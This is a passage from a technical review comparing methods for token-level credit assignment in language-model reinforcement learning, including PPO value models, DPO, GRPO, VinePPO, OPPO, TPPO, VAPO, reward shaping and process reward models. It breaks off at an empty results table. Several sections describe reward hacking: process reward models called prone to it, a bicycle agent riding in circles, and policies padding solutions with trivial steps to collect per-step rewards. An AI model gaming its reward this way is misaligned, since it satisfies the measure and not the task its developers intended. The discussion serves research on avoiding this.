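The early results favoured DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Meta also preferred DPO for Llama 3, reporting in 2024 that it needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

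In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, DPO won 66.6% of comparisons on summaries, slightly less than PPO. It did better than PPO on the two dialogue tasks, winning 39.0% against PPO's 29.2% on one and 61.9% against 32.0% on the other. The largest gap comes from the Llama run in which PPO's responses were so short. DPO's responses averaged 104 tokens in that run, so the two policies differed greatly in length as well as in quality. RLOO with four responses beat DPO on all three tasks.

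Contrary to the early studies, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO and the other methods in all their dialogue and programming tests. Their PPO depended on details that others had neglected: large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. The differences between studies may therefore reflect how carefully each team tuned PPO.

Ivison and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training models on many preference datasets. PPO did better than DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general areas. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, so for a team with a limited budget, the choice of data matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

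It is not obvious why PPO should outperform DPO. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and no human judges the responses that the policy writes during training, so sampling adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They prove that the two methods give the same result if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, judging a response is often simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from a modest number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. DPO has to learn writing, the more complicated skill, directly from the same comparisons.

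One test of this compared ordinary DPO with an online version on summarisation. The online version draws new responses from the policy and has a reward model label them. It beat ordinary DPO, although both relied on the same human comparisons. The advantage disappeared when the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly more difficult than judging one.

*DeepSeekMath* provides related evidence from mathematics by comparing two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One method samples the solutions once from the starting model, while the other samples them repeatedly from the current policy. The two performed about equally early in training, but sampling from the current policy was clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from its starting point.

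PPO differs from DPO in using fresh responses, a separate reward model and a value model. RLOO and GRPO also use fresh responses and a reward model but have no value model, and RLOO also beat DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. PPO's wins over DPO are therefore best read as evidence for training on fresh, scored responses, not for the value model in particular. A test of the value model has to train on fresh, scored responses in every condition and change only how the method divides credit among the tokens.

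## The case for obtaining per-token credit without a standard value model

Even if tokens deserve different credit, a network that predicts one number per prefix may not be able to supply it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segment Policy Optimization* that each prompt is in effect a separate environment, with its own ways to succeed and fail, and that training produces only a few responses to each, perhaps eight. A value model has to generalise from those responses to prefixes it was not trained on. The alternatives take per-token credit from extra samples, from probabilities that a language model can compute without a new network, or from a reward that arrives before the end of the response.

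### Measuring value by sampling

One can estimate the value of a prefix by having the policy write several continuations and averaging their scores, rather than by predicting it with a model. If six of nine continuations reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.67. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and it doesn't lag behind policy updates because the current policy writes the continuations.

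VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the value model's predictions with these averages and otherwise keeps PPO, so comparing it with PPO nearly isolates the effect of how credit is divided. It splits a solution into steps at places such as line breaks, samples nine continuations at each boundary, and gives every token in a step the change in estimated value across that step. On GSM8K and MATH, with checked answers, it beat PPO. Even with the extra sampling, it needed as little as a third of the training time to match PPO's best accuracy.

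Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked PPO's value model by comparing its predictions for many prefixes with estimates of their true value, each made from a large number of sampled continuations. Many predictions were far off, and they ranked alternative next steps from the same prefix barely better than chance. The value model's errors grew as solutions went on, while VinePPO's estimates became more accurate, probably because less is undecided late in a solution. If a value model's predictions do not distinguish good next steps from bad ones, its per-token advantages are mostly noise. However, these results apply only to the value models in those runs and do not rule out a better one.

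### What the measurements cost

Measuring value at 10 points in a 1,000-token response (at the prompt and after every 100 tokens up to the 900th), with eight continuations at each point, requires the policy to generate 80 continuations. Those from the prompt run to about 1,000 tokens and those from the last point to about 100, so the average is about 550 and the total is about 44,000 tokens, or 44 times the length of the response. At DeepSeek-R1's average response length of 23,000 tokens, measuring value at 10 evenly spaced points would take about a million tokens.

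Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the value. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error of each estimate is 0.18, and that of the difference between two estimates is 0.25. A step that raises the chance of success by 0.1 therefore can't be distinguished from noise in a single response. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

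Even so, a rough estimate of a step's effect can be better than none. If a step makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time, a method that gives all tokens the same weight puts an average squared weight of 0.25 on that step, which is entirely noise. Estimating the step's effect from eight continuations at each end reduces this to 0.06. This may be why Guo and colleagues found four or nine continuations per point sufficient.

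### Longer segments and shared samples

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by measuring less often. Their method, SPO, finds tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, since the solution could have gone another way there, and ends a segment after every five of them. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with checked answers, and SPO reached 56.7%, 6 to 12 percentage points above PPO and GRPO. Ending segments after every two low-probability tokens was only slightly better than after every five, but ending them after every 100 was much worse. Credit for single tokens may therefore add little to credit for short segments.

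Much of SPO's lead over GRPO came from a simple rule of updating only the low-probability tokens in each segment. Adding this rule to GRPO raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, which closed 7.9 points of the 11-point gap without estimating any values. Removing the rule from SPO lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points.

For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues reuse the continuations as training data. The policy writes six openings, six continuations of each and six endings for each of those, which makes 216 complete solutions. The value of a segment is the average over the solutions that grow from it, and its advantage is the difference from the segments that share its parent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked answers, the results on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, depended heavily on how much the model could write:

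| Length limit in the test (tokens) | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 84.8% |

Tran, Yao and Yu, in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid extra sampling by arranging an ordinary group of responses into a tree based on their shared prefixes. This can separate good steps from bad ones only where several responses share a prefix. The model mainly learned from the tree to reach its answer sooner.

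### ProbePO: a few measurements in chosen places

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO and fixes a budget of 40 continuations for each group of eight responses. This allows five measurements of eight continuations each, or fewer than one per response. The method takes these measurements at boundaries between reasoning steps, giving priority to those where the policy is most uncertain of its next token.

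ProbePO then moves each estimate a third of the way towards the group's average reward to reduce noise. Suppose half the group succeeded, and one response failed even though all eight continuations from its midpoint succeeded. The raw estimate of 1 at the midpoint becomes 0.83, so the expected reward rose by 0.33 over the first half of the response and fell by 0.83 over the second. ProbePO divides these changes by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and shifts them so that the average over all tokens stays at GRPO's value of −1. The first half gets a weight of +0.17 and the second −2.17, whereas GRPO would give both −1.

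On mathematics problems with checked answers, ProbePO beat GRPO in all 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, with average gains of 1.7 to 2.9 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it also beat VinePPO on all six benchmarks, averaging 19.3% against 17.3%, and used 76% less training time. VinePPO generated about 27,000 extra continuations per update, while ProbePO generated at most 2,560.

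GRPO averaged 17.6% in the same tests, slightly more than VinePPO, so dense measurement gave no advantage there. Saving computation cannot explain why ProbePO was more accurate than VinePPO. The difference probably came at least partly from shrinking noisy estimates toward the group average, since accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average when Hu and colleagues removed this step. Accuracy fell by about as much (1.3 points) when they chose the places to measure at random, although the uncertainty score tracked the importance of a boundary only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.27. With equal training time, ProbePO still led GRPO by 2 points.

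Hu and colleagues also reran SPO's tree method and found that it performed worse than GRPO on two of the three models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Guo and colleagues had reported their large gains. Rankings among these methods evidently depend on the training setup and on how well each team tuned the baseline.

Nobody in this line of work has shown that sampling helps with human preferences. A reward model could score the continuations, but the estimates would include its errors. Sampling also requires returning to a prefix and trying again, which is trivial for text but not for an agent that has already sent an email.

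### VIMPO: value from the distance to the reference model

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, need no continuations beyond an ordinary group of responses. Like KLQ, they begin with the token-level formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In logarithms, it makes β log(π / π_ref) equal to Q(s, a) minus a term that depends only on the prefix. Averaged over the policy's own choice of token, the log-ratio becomes the KL divergence at that prefix, and Q becomes V. Subtracting the average removes the unknown term and leaves the central identity:

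β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − β KL(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right side is the advantage. For the best policy, a token's advantage is therefore β times the amount by which its log-ratio exceeds the average log-ratio at that prefix, which is the KL divergence there. For example, if β is 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.1, and the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the token's log-ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and its advantage is 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.10) ≈ 0.06.

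The identity assumes a policy that is already optimal at every prefix. It also defines Q as the expected reward without later KL penalties, which departs from the usual RLHF objective. Kang and colleagues use two terms to train an imperfect policy towards the identity. The advantages over a whole response should add up to the reward minus the value of the prompt, which they estimate by the group's average reward, so the first term penalises the squared difference between that sum and its target. The second term is a PPO update that uses the left side of the identity as the advantage.

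Only the PPO term distinguishes between tokens. The gradient of the squared gap pushes the log-probability of every token in the response by the same amount, much as a single-action method does. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every advantage in the PPO term is zero. Later, the PPO term favours tokens whose probability has already risen by more than the average, so it amplifies earlier changes whether or not they were right. With β set to 0.0005, as in the main experiment, a correct response in a group that succeeds half the time satisfies the identity only if its log-ratios exceed their averages by a total of 1,000, which the policy is unlikely to approach.

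VIMPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO in the one comparison available. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with checked answers, the average over four benchmarks was 39.5% for VIMPO and 37.4% for GRPO. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2% after 200 steps. Removing the PPO term slowed training. These are single runs with settings tuned for VIMPO, and the researchers did not compare it with PPO.

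### OPPO: updating the chance of success

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat each token as a piece of evidence about whether the response will succeed. Let V be the probability of success before a token. Bayes' rule says how the odds of success, V / (1 − V), change once the token is known:

new odds = old odds × λ, where λ = P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If a token is three times as common in successful responses as in failed ones, given the same prefix, it triples the odds of success. The token's advantage is V after the token minus V before it. This identity is exact, but the two probabilities in λ are unknown. OPPO replaces them with quantities that a language model can compute in one extra pass over the response. It uses the token's probability when the prompt also contains the correct answer as the probability given success, and the token's ordinary probability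 as the probability given failure.

OPPO uses a token's normal probability in place of its probability in failed responses. This is accurate when V is near zero, because almost all responses then fail, but it can be inaccurate at higher values of V. Suppose V is 0.5 and a token has a probability of 0.4 normally and 0.6 with the answer in view. OPPO calculates λ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so V rises to 0.6. But if half of all responses succeed and the token has a probability of 0.6 in those, its probability in the others must be 0.2 to give 0.4 overall. The true λ is therefore 0.6/0.2 = 3, and V should rise to 0.75.

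The substitute for success causes more trouble. A model that has seen the answer may prefer a token simply because it resembles the answer, even in a flawed argument. OPPO therefore keeps only the size of each token's credit and takes the sign from the response as a whole, before normalising across the group. With this step, OPPO reached 49.5% accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Without it, reward collapsed after about 150 updates and accuracy fell to 43.0%. However, taking the sign from the whole response loses much of the expected benefit of per-token credit. OPPO can concentrate the blame for a failure on the tokens that seemed to matter, but it also blames a decisive good step in a failed response.

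All these results are for a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. OPPO's advantage over GRPO grew with response length. On MATH-500, the two were within a point of each other for responses of up to 256 tokens, but OPPO led by 62.8% to 52.0% for responses of more than 1,024 tokens. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to compute the probabilities raised the AIME result to 51.3%, though part of that gain may be knowledge transferred from the larger model. The method has no obvious use for a request such as "write a kind reply to my landlord", because there is no correct answer to put in the prompt.

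He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, assign credit to tokens without using the correct answer. They interrupt the model before and after a token, make it answer at once, and give the token credit for any fall in the model's uncertainty about its answer. Combined with a reward for the whole response based on checked answers, this shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions by 47% without loss of accuracy. However, the token credit measures progress towards any answer, so a token that makes the model confident of a wrong one earns the same bonus.

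### Spreading the reward over the tokens

A different approach changes the reward. If each token has its own reward, less depends on tracing a distant score back to its causes.

In *Dense Reward for Free in RLHF* (2024), Alex Chan and colleagues proposed a way to assign per-token credit with little extra computation. A reward model produces its score at the last token, drawing on earlier tokens to different degrees, as shown by its attention weights. The method divides the score among the tokens in proportion to those weights. If four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the score is 2.0, their rewards are 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Chan and colleagues used learned reward models rather than checked answers, and reported faster and more stable training. But a token can have a large weight because it is bad. In this example, the second token would receive the largest reward even if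 it were a factual error in an otherwise excellent reply.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtain token rewards that can be negative. They first train a model with DPO on preference comparisons. The implicit score that this model gives a response is a sum over tokens, and their method, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), pays out each part at its own token:

reward for token a = β log( π_DPO(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

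With β = 0.1, a token that DPO made three times as likely gets a reward of 0.11, and one that it made a third as likely gets −0.11. PPO then trains a policy on these rewards. RTO scored 7.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, both judged by a language model, than PPO trained with a single final score. It matched PPO while using an eighth of the data. This is the best evidence from preference data that finer credit helps, although RTO changes the source of the reward as well as its timing.

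If PPO's KL penalty uses the same β as DPO, the reward minus the penalty is β log(π_DPO / π), and its average is highest when the policy equals the DPO model. In theory, PPO can therefore improve on that model only if the penalty has a different strength or the reward contains something else.

### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards are risky because the policy will learn to collect them even when that doesn't serve the original goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which ones are safe. They discuss a program that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

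Their remedy is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step. For text without discounting, this is:

added reward = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the added rewards sum to −Φ(prompt), whatever tokens the policy chooses. This shifts every policy's average reward for that prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, with or without a KL penalty. In the bicycle example, the agent would lose the reward for approaching the goal when it moved away again. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

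Suppose that a grader pays 0.2 for every step it considers sound, and that a right answer earns 1. Compare this with shaping in which the prompt has a potential of 0.5:

| Response | Total with 0.2 per sound step | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps, right answer | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 15 sound but trivial steps, wrong answer | 3.0 | −0.5 |

When every correct step earns the same reward, the policy does best by padding its solution with obvious truths. The problem comes from adding up the grader's verdicts, even though each verdict is correct.

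RTO's rewards pass this test in theory. If DPO training were exact, they would sum to the reward for the response minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Attention-based rewards also keep the total unchanged, but their weights depend on the complete response, so a later token can change an earlier token's share. PPO doesn't credit the later token for that change, because it credits a token only with rewards from its own position onward.

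A safe reward can still be useless. RED, another method for preference-based rewards, rewards each token by the change in the reward model's output from one prefix to the next. These changes cancel as the theorem requires, but nothing in the training gave the intermediate outputs any meaning. In the summary whose outputs Huang and colleagues printed, the final question mark alone would receive a reward of 2.07.

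### Grading the steps

Process reward models are trained to judge the steps of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of model-written mathematics solutions as correct or not, collecting about 800,000 labels. They used the trained model to choose among finished solutions, where it did better than a model trained only on final answers, but they did not use it to train a policy. The labels are human judgements of correctness, rather than preferences or checked answers, and they are expensive to collect.

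In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the human graders by continuing each partial solution several times and labelling the step according to whether the continuations reached the known answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on the resulting step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The labels measure much the same thing as VinePPO's averages, but Math-Shepherd collects them once, from a fixed policy, and trains a network to predict them.

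That saves sampling during training but leaves a fixed reward model that the policy can exploit. Shan and colleagues describe process reward models as highly prone to reward hacking and often poor at generalising. DeepSeek abandoned them for R1 for similar reasons, and added that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. PRIME, a 2025 method by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, keeps updating its process reward model during training, using only checks on final answers. This lets the reward model adapt as the policy changes, but requires training another network alongside it.

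Paying for changes in the grader's estimate, instead of for the estimate itself, removes the incentive to pad. With λ = 1, the rewards from a given token to the end then add up to:

R(x, y) − Φ(sₜ)

This is the ordinary reward minus a baseline, and PPO uses its value model as such a baseline. A step grader used this way is a value model trained in advance, and it reduces noise only to the extent that it predicts the current policy's chance of success.

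## Whether value models learn which tokens mattered, and whether it pays

The case for PPO's value model rests on two claims. One is that a learned value model can distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones. The other is that crediting tokens individually produces a better policy for the same amount of computation. Either claim can be true without the other. A value model that cannot distinguish individual tokens may still provide a good baseline for each prompt, and an accurate one may improve the policy too little to justify the extra computation.

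### PPO's collapse on long reasoning, and the repair

PPO with standard RLHF settings failed badly on long mathematical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance used it to train a 32-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with checked answers. The policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 5.6%. GRPO reached 35.8% with the same 8,000-token limit.

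The researchers blamed the value model's biased starting point and the fading of the final reward at λ = 0.95. Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy before PPO starts. It then uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. VC-PPO raised accuracy to 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. On graduate-level science questions and programming contests, however, the two methods were within a point of each other.

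PPO's results can depend on how long the value model is pretrained. When Yuan and colleagues compared policies after 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspected that the value model had overfitted in the longest pretraining run.

The most informative of their tests varied the policy's λ and kept the value model's at 1:

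| λ for the policy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

With λ = 1, the value model serves only as a baseline, and PPO did worse than GRPO. PPO did better than GRPO only when the value model's later predictions also entered the advantages, which suggests that those predictions held useful information about individual parts of a response. But less noisy training could also explain the improvement. With λ = 0.99, the final reward has almost no direct effect on tokens more than 500 places from the end. If the predictions hardly change over those earlier tokens, the tokens get almost no update, which makes training less noisy even if the value model hasn't learned which tokens mattered.

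Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite in RLHF, where reward fell steadily as λ dropped below 1. The two results are compatible if their value model was too inaccurate for its later predictions to help.

### VAPO against methods without a value model

*VAPO*, published by the same company a month later, adds five more changes to VC-PPO's two. On AIME 2024, it took the same size of policy to 60.4%, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61. The published scores for comparable models trained without a value model were 50 for DAPO and 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO. Removing one change at a time gave these results:

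| Change removed | AIME 2024 | Does the change concern the value model or λ? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| Value pretraining | 11 | yes |
| Separate λ for policy and value model | 33 | yes |
| λ adapted to the response's length | 45 | yes |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 | no |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 | no |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 | no |
| 16 responses per prompt instead of one | 55 | no |

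The three changes that concern the value model or λ matter most, but that shows only that a PPO system fails when its value model is bad. The evidence on whether a good value model beats having none is the comparison with DAPO, which has no value model. DAPO already had the clipping change, the equal token weights and several responses per prompt, but not the extra imitation of correct responses. Without that imitation, VAPO scored 54, so only about 4 points of its 10-point lead might be due to the value model. The DAPO score also comes from DAPO's own publication, not from a new run alongside VAPO.

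For most tokens, VAPO's training signal comes almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions. Its formula for λ has a constant of 0.05, which gives λ = 0.998 for a 10,000-token response, so the final reward's weight falls to 37% at 500 tokens from the end and to less than 0.01% at the middle. A policy could hardly reach 60% if the changes in predictions were pure noise.

VAPO did less well in an outside test by Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO. They trained smaller models with several methods and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, VAPO averaged 32.0%, ordinary PPO 34.6% and GRPO 35.4%. With 8 billion parameters, VAPO averaged 37.6%, PPO 37.5% and GRPO 38.5%. Their description of the VAPO baseline lists the clipping change, the adapted λ and the imitation of correct responses, but not value pretraining, the step whose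 removal hurt performance most in ByteDance's tests.

### Do the predictions change at the right tokens?

A policy's final accuracy is only indirect evidence of how accurate its value model is. A direct test is to compare the value model's predictions with success rates sampled from the same prefixes. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this when they developed VinePPO, and found that the value model they tested ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

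*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness from preliminary experiments and illustrates it with two responses. The value model's prediction did not fall at the mistake that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had produced it. The paper attributes this to the value model predicting whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is. This explanation is incomplete, because an exact value model's prediction would still fall at a mistake that made a right answer less likely, and would stay level only if the policy usually recovered.

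Wang and colleagues made the largest measurement. At five checkpoints in the training of an 8-billion-parameter policy, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts and cut each response off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the policy write 128 continuations from each point, then checked whether the value model's prediction and the sampled success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. For standard PPO, the directions agreed 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Guessing would give 50%, so the value model did about as well as chance at first and slightly worse by the end.

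Even a perfect value model would score well below 100% on this test, because the estimates it is judged against are noisy. When the true chance of success is near 50%, the difference between two estimates from 128 continuations has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A step that raises the chance by 3 points would therefore appear to lower it about a third of the time. The test also gives trivial and decisive changes equal weight. A stricter version, which kept only changes larger than their standard error, gave similar results.

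Shan and colleagues found more signal when they tested whether a value model could pick, from several candidate passages for the same prompt, the one that gave the policy the best chance of success. A standard value model, pretrained on a frozen policy, picked the best of two 60.4% of the time, the best of four 38.8% and the best of eight 20.4%. Random picks would be right 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time, so as a multiple of chance the value model did better with eight candidates than with two, although the researchers describe its accuracy as falling quickly towards chance as the number of candidates grows. A carefully prepared value model can therefore learn something about which passages help, but not enough to make its estimate for any one passage reliable. The value models in ordinary PPO runs seem to learn less, and may lose what they learn as the policy changes.

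### TPPO: predictions as a running total

A standard value model makes a separate prediction at every prefix, and nothing in its design links one prediction to the next. Wang and colleagues link them through the same form of Bayes' rule that OPPO uses, in which each token multiplies the odds of success by some factor. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding. Their value model therefore outputs one number f at each position, adds up all the numbers so far, and turns the total into a probability:

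V(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) )

If the first four outputs are 0, 0.5, −3 and 0, the predictions are 0.50, 0.62, 0.08 and 0.08. The −3 at the third token lowers the prediction there and at every later token, unless later outputs offset it.

The training data is the same as in PPO: the final result of each response, with no extra samples and no labels for steps. At every position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result R. Since each output affects all later predictions, its gradient adds up their errors:

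gradient for output i = (1/T) Σ (Vₜ − R), summed over positions t from i to the end

For two neighbouring tokens, these gradients differ by only (Vᵢ − R)/T, which is at most 0.001 in a 1,000-token response. A single response therefore provides almost no information about which of the two mattered. The network has to learn this from many responses, as a standard value model does. Bayes' rule also doesn't guarantee that the outputs match the true factors.

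With eight responses per prompt, TPPO raised average accuracy from PPO's 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. With one response per prompt, the larger policy still reached 44.9%.

### Why a two-point gain in accuracy went with eight points in performance

To isolate the effect of the running total, Wang and colleagues froze a policy and trained different value models on its responses. Standard value models predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time with squared error and 50.7% with the logarithmic loss, compared with 52.7% for TPPO's value model. So small an improvement in judging steps seems unlikely to raise a policy's accuracy by 7 or 8 points on its own.

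The gap widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 points when the policy and the value model trained together, but partly because PPO's value model got worse. The direction in which predictions move from one step to the next may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the main experiments used λ = 1, so the predictions served only as a baseline. The noise in training then depends on how close the predictions are to the true values, whether or not they move the right way. On AIME responses, TPPO's predictions were closer than PPO's to the sampled values at every position tested.

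The researchers also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. That figure looks like strong evidence of better credit, but it probably reflects something else. With λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, any prediction between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage in a successful response and a negative one in a failure. The sampled reference has the same sign, except when all 128 continuations end the same way as the original response. The reference advantage is then exactly zero, and any prediction short of exactly 0 or 1 counts as wrong. The measure therefore mostly records how often the outcome was still open. The same paper's counts of intervals in which the sampled success rate changed at all bear this out:

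| Policy updates | Extra share of intervals with any change, TPPO over PPO (points) | TPPO's gain in correct signs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

The two columns are nearly the same. In both, PPO's policy reached a point from which every continuation had the same result more often than TPPO's did. TPPO's policy kept more variety in its choices and had smaller gradients, so TPPO may have done better because its training was steadier.

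The small size of the value model's outputs supports the same conclusion. The first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.002. If those figures describe the variation across prompts and tokens, the first prediction was about 0.49 for every prompt, however easy or hard. Lowering the predicted chance of success from 80% to 5% would change the log-odds by 4.3 and require about 2,000 later outputs of typical size, added together. Such a value model gives a baseline that changes gradually over the response and would rarely register a sudden mistake.

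In other tests, both the running total and the loss mattered. A standard value model with the logarithmic loss did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO, and a running total trained with squared error deteriorated early.

### How TPPO compares with GRPO

TPPO beat GRPO by 6.2 points with the 4-billion-parameter policy and by 7.4 with the 8-billion-parameter one. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat GRPO by only 0.85 points (19.88% against 19.03%) but beat PPO by 3.6. Wang and colleagues did not report repeated training runs or a comparison at equal computation.

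Wang and colleagues' GRPO baseline also looks weak. Shan and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, using the same response limit and number of responses per prompt. On the six tests that both groups used, their GRPO policies averaged 50.0% over three runs. Wang and colleagues reported averages of 50.1% for TPPO and 43.4% for GRPO on those tests. The groups used different training problems and may have checked answers differently, so this does not show that GRPO equals TPPO. But their GRPO results differed by 6.6 points, about as much as the gain credited to the new value model.

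### Larger value models did not predict better

Shan and colleagues tested whether standard value models are inaccurate because they are too small. They held the policy fixed so that the correct values would not change. They trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds each and tuning the learning rate and amount of data for each size. They compared the models' predictions with sampled success rates at about 14,000 points in partial solutions. The average error was about the same at every size, but it varied sharply from seed to seed.

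Their explanation is about what such a network can compute. A standard value model has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of successive steps of computation however long the problem is. The class of problems that this kind of network can solve is called TC⁰. It is widely believed, though not proved, to be smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Earlier theoretical work constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no standard value model can represent those functions, however wide it is. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit, because each new token adds another step.

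The argument shows that the network cannot represent some value functions. It doesn't show that this applies to the chance of solving a school or competition problem, and PPO needs only a good approximation. The theory also allows the written reasoning to grow with the problem, whereas the researchers capped theirs at 1,024 tokens. The experimental results also fit other explanations. Each response yields a single right-or-wrong result, which is a noisy target for hundreds of predictions, and adding parameters does not reduce that noise. The variation between seeds also fits the theory poorly. If the network's design set the limit, careful training should bring every seed up to about the same level, so the widely scattered results suggest that there were also problems with training.

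Other designs also suggest that size is not the main problem. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with two value models of 1.7 billion parameters each. The policy did about 3% better than with a full-sized value model, and training used 20% less peak memory and took about 20 seconds less per step. One small value model was not enough, and two copies of it made almost identical predictions because they started from the same pretrained network. Liu and colleagues made the copies differ by training each on a different half of the responses to every prompt, then averaged their predictions. The benefit appeared in runs that reused each batch of responses many times, which may be where a value model helps most.

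*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses plain linear regression to predict the policy's success rate on a prompt. The method, POISE, uses the policy's internal states as it processes the prompt and generates a response, along with a few measures of its uncertainty about its tokens. Across mathematics, programming, tool use and instruction following, this was often more accurate than a separate value model as large as the policy. The comparison favoured the regression, which had access to a sample response while the value model had only the prompt. Still, if a linear formula can predict a prompt's difficulty from the policy's internal states, a lack of computing steps is not what makes that prediction hard, though the same may not be true of judging a half-finished proof.

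### A value model that reasons first

Shan and colleagues built a value model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and then gives its prediction as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by ten. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. To limit computation, the value model makes one prediction per passage of about 120 tokens.

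It first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is its prediction and r is the actual result, 0 or 1. Predicting the true chance of success gives the highest average reward. If that chance is 0.3, a prediction of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a prediction of 0 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1. Most of the accuracy came from reinforcement learning, which reduced the average squared error from 0.137 after imitation to 0.051. GPT-5, with the same prompt but no training, had an error of 0.129.

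This value model's errors fell as it grew, and varied much less between seeds. In the test with several candidate passages, it picked the best of two 71.1% of the time and the best of eight 33.2%, compared with 60.4% and 20.4% for the standard value model. On problems like those in training, the squared error fell modestly, from 0.067 to 0.053, or from a typical miss of 26 percentage points to 23. Some of this error is noise in the sampled success rates. On less familiar problems, including AIME 2024 and graduate-level science, the error fell by about half, which could matter more as training changes the policy.

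The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies for 200 steps each. These are the average accuracies over six mathematics tests:

| Method | Main run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
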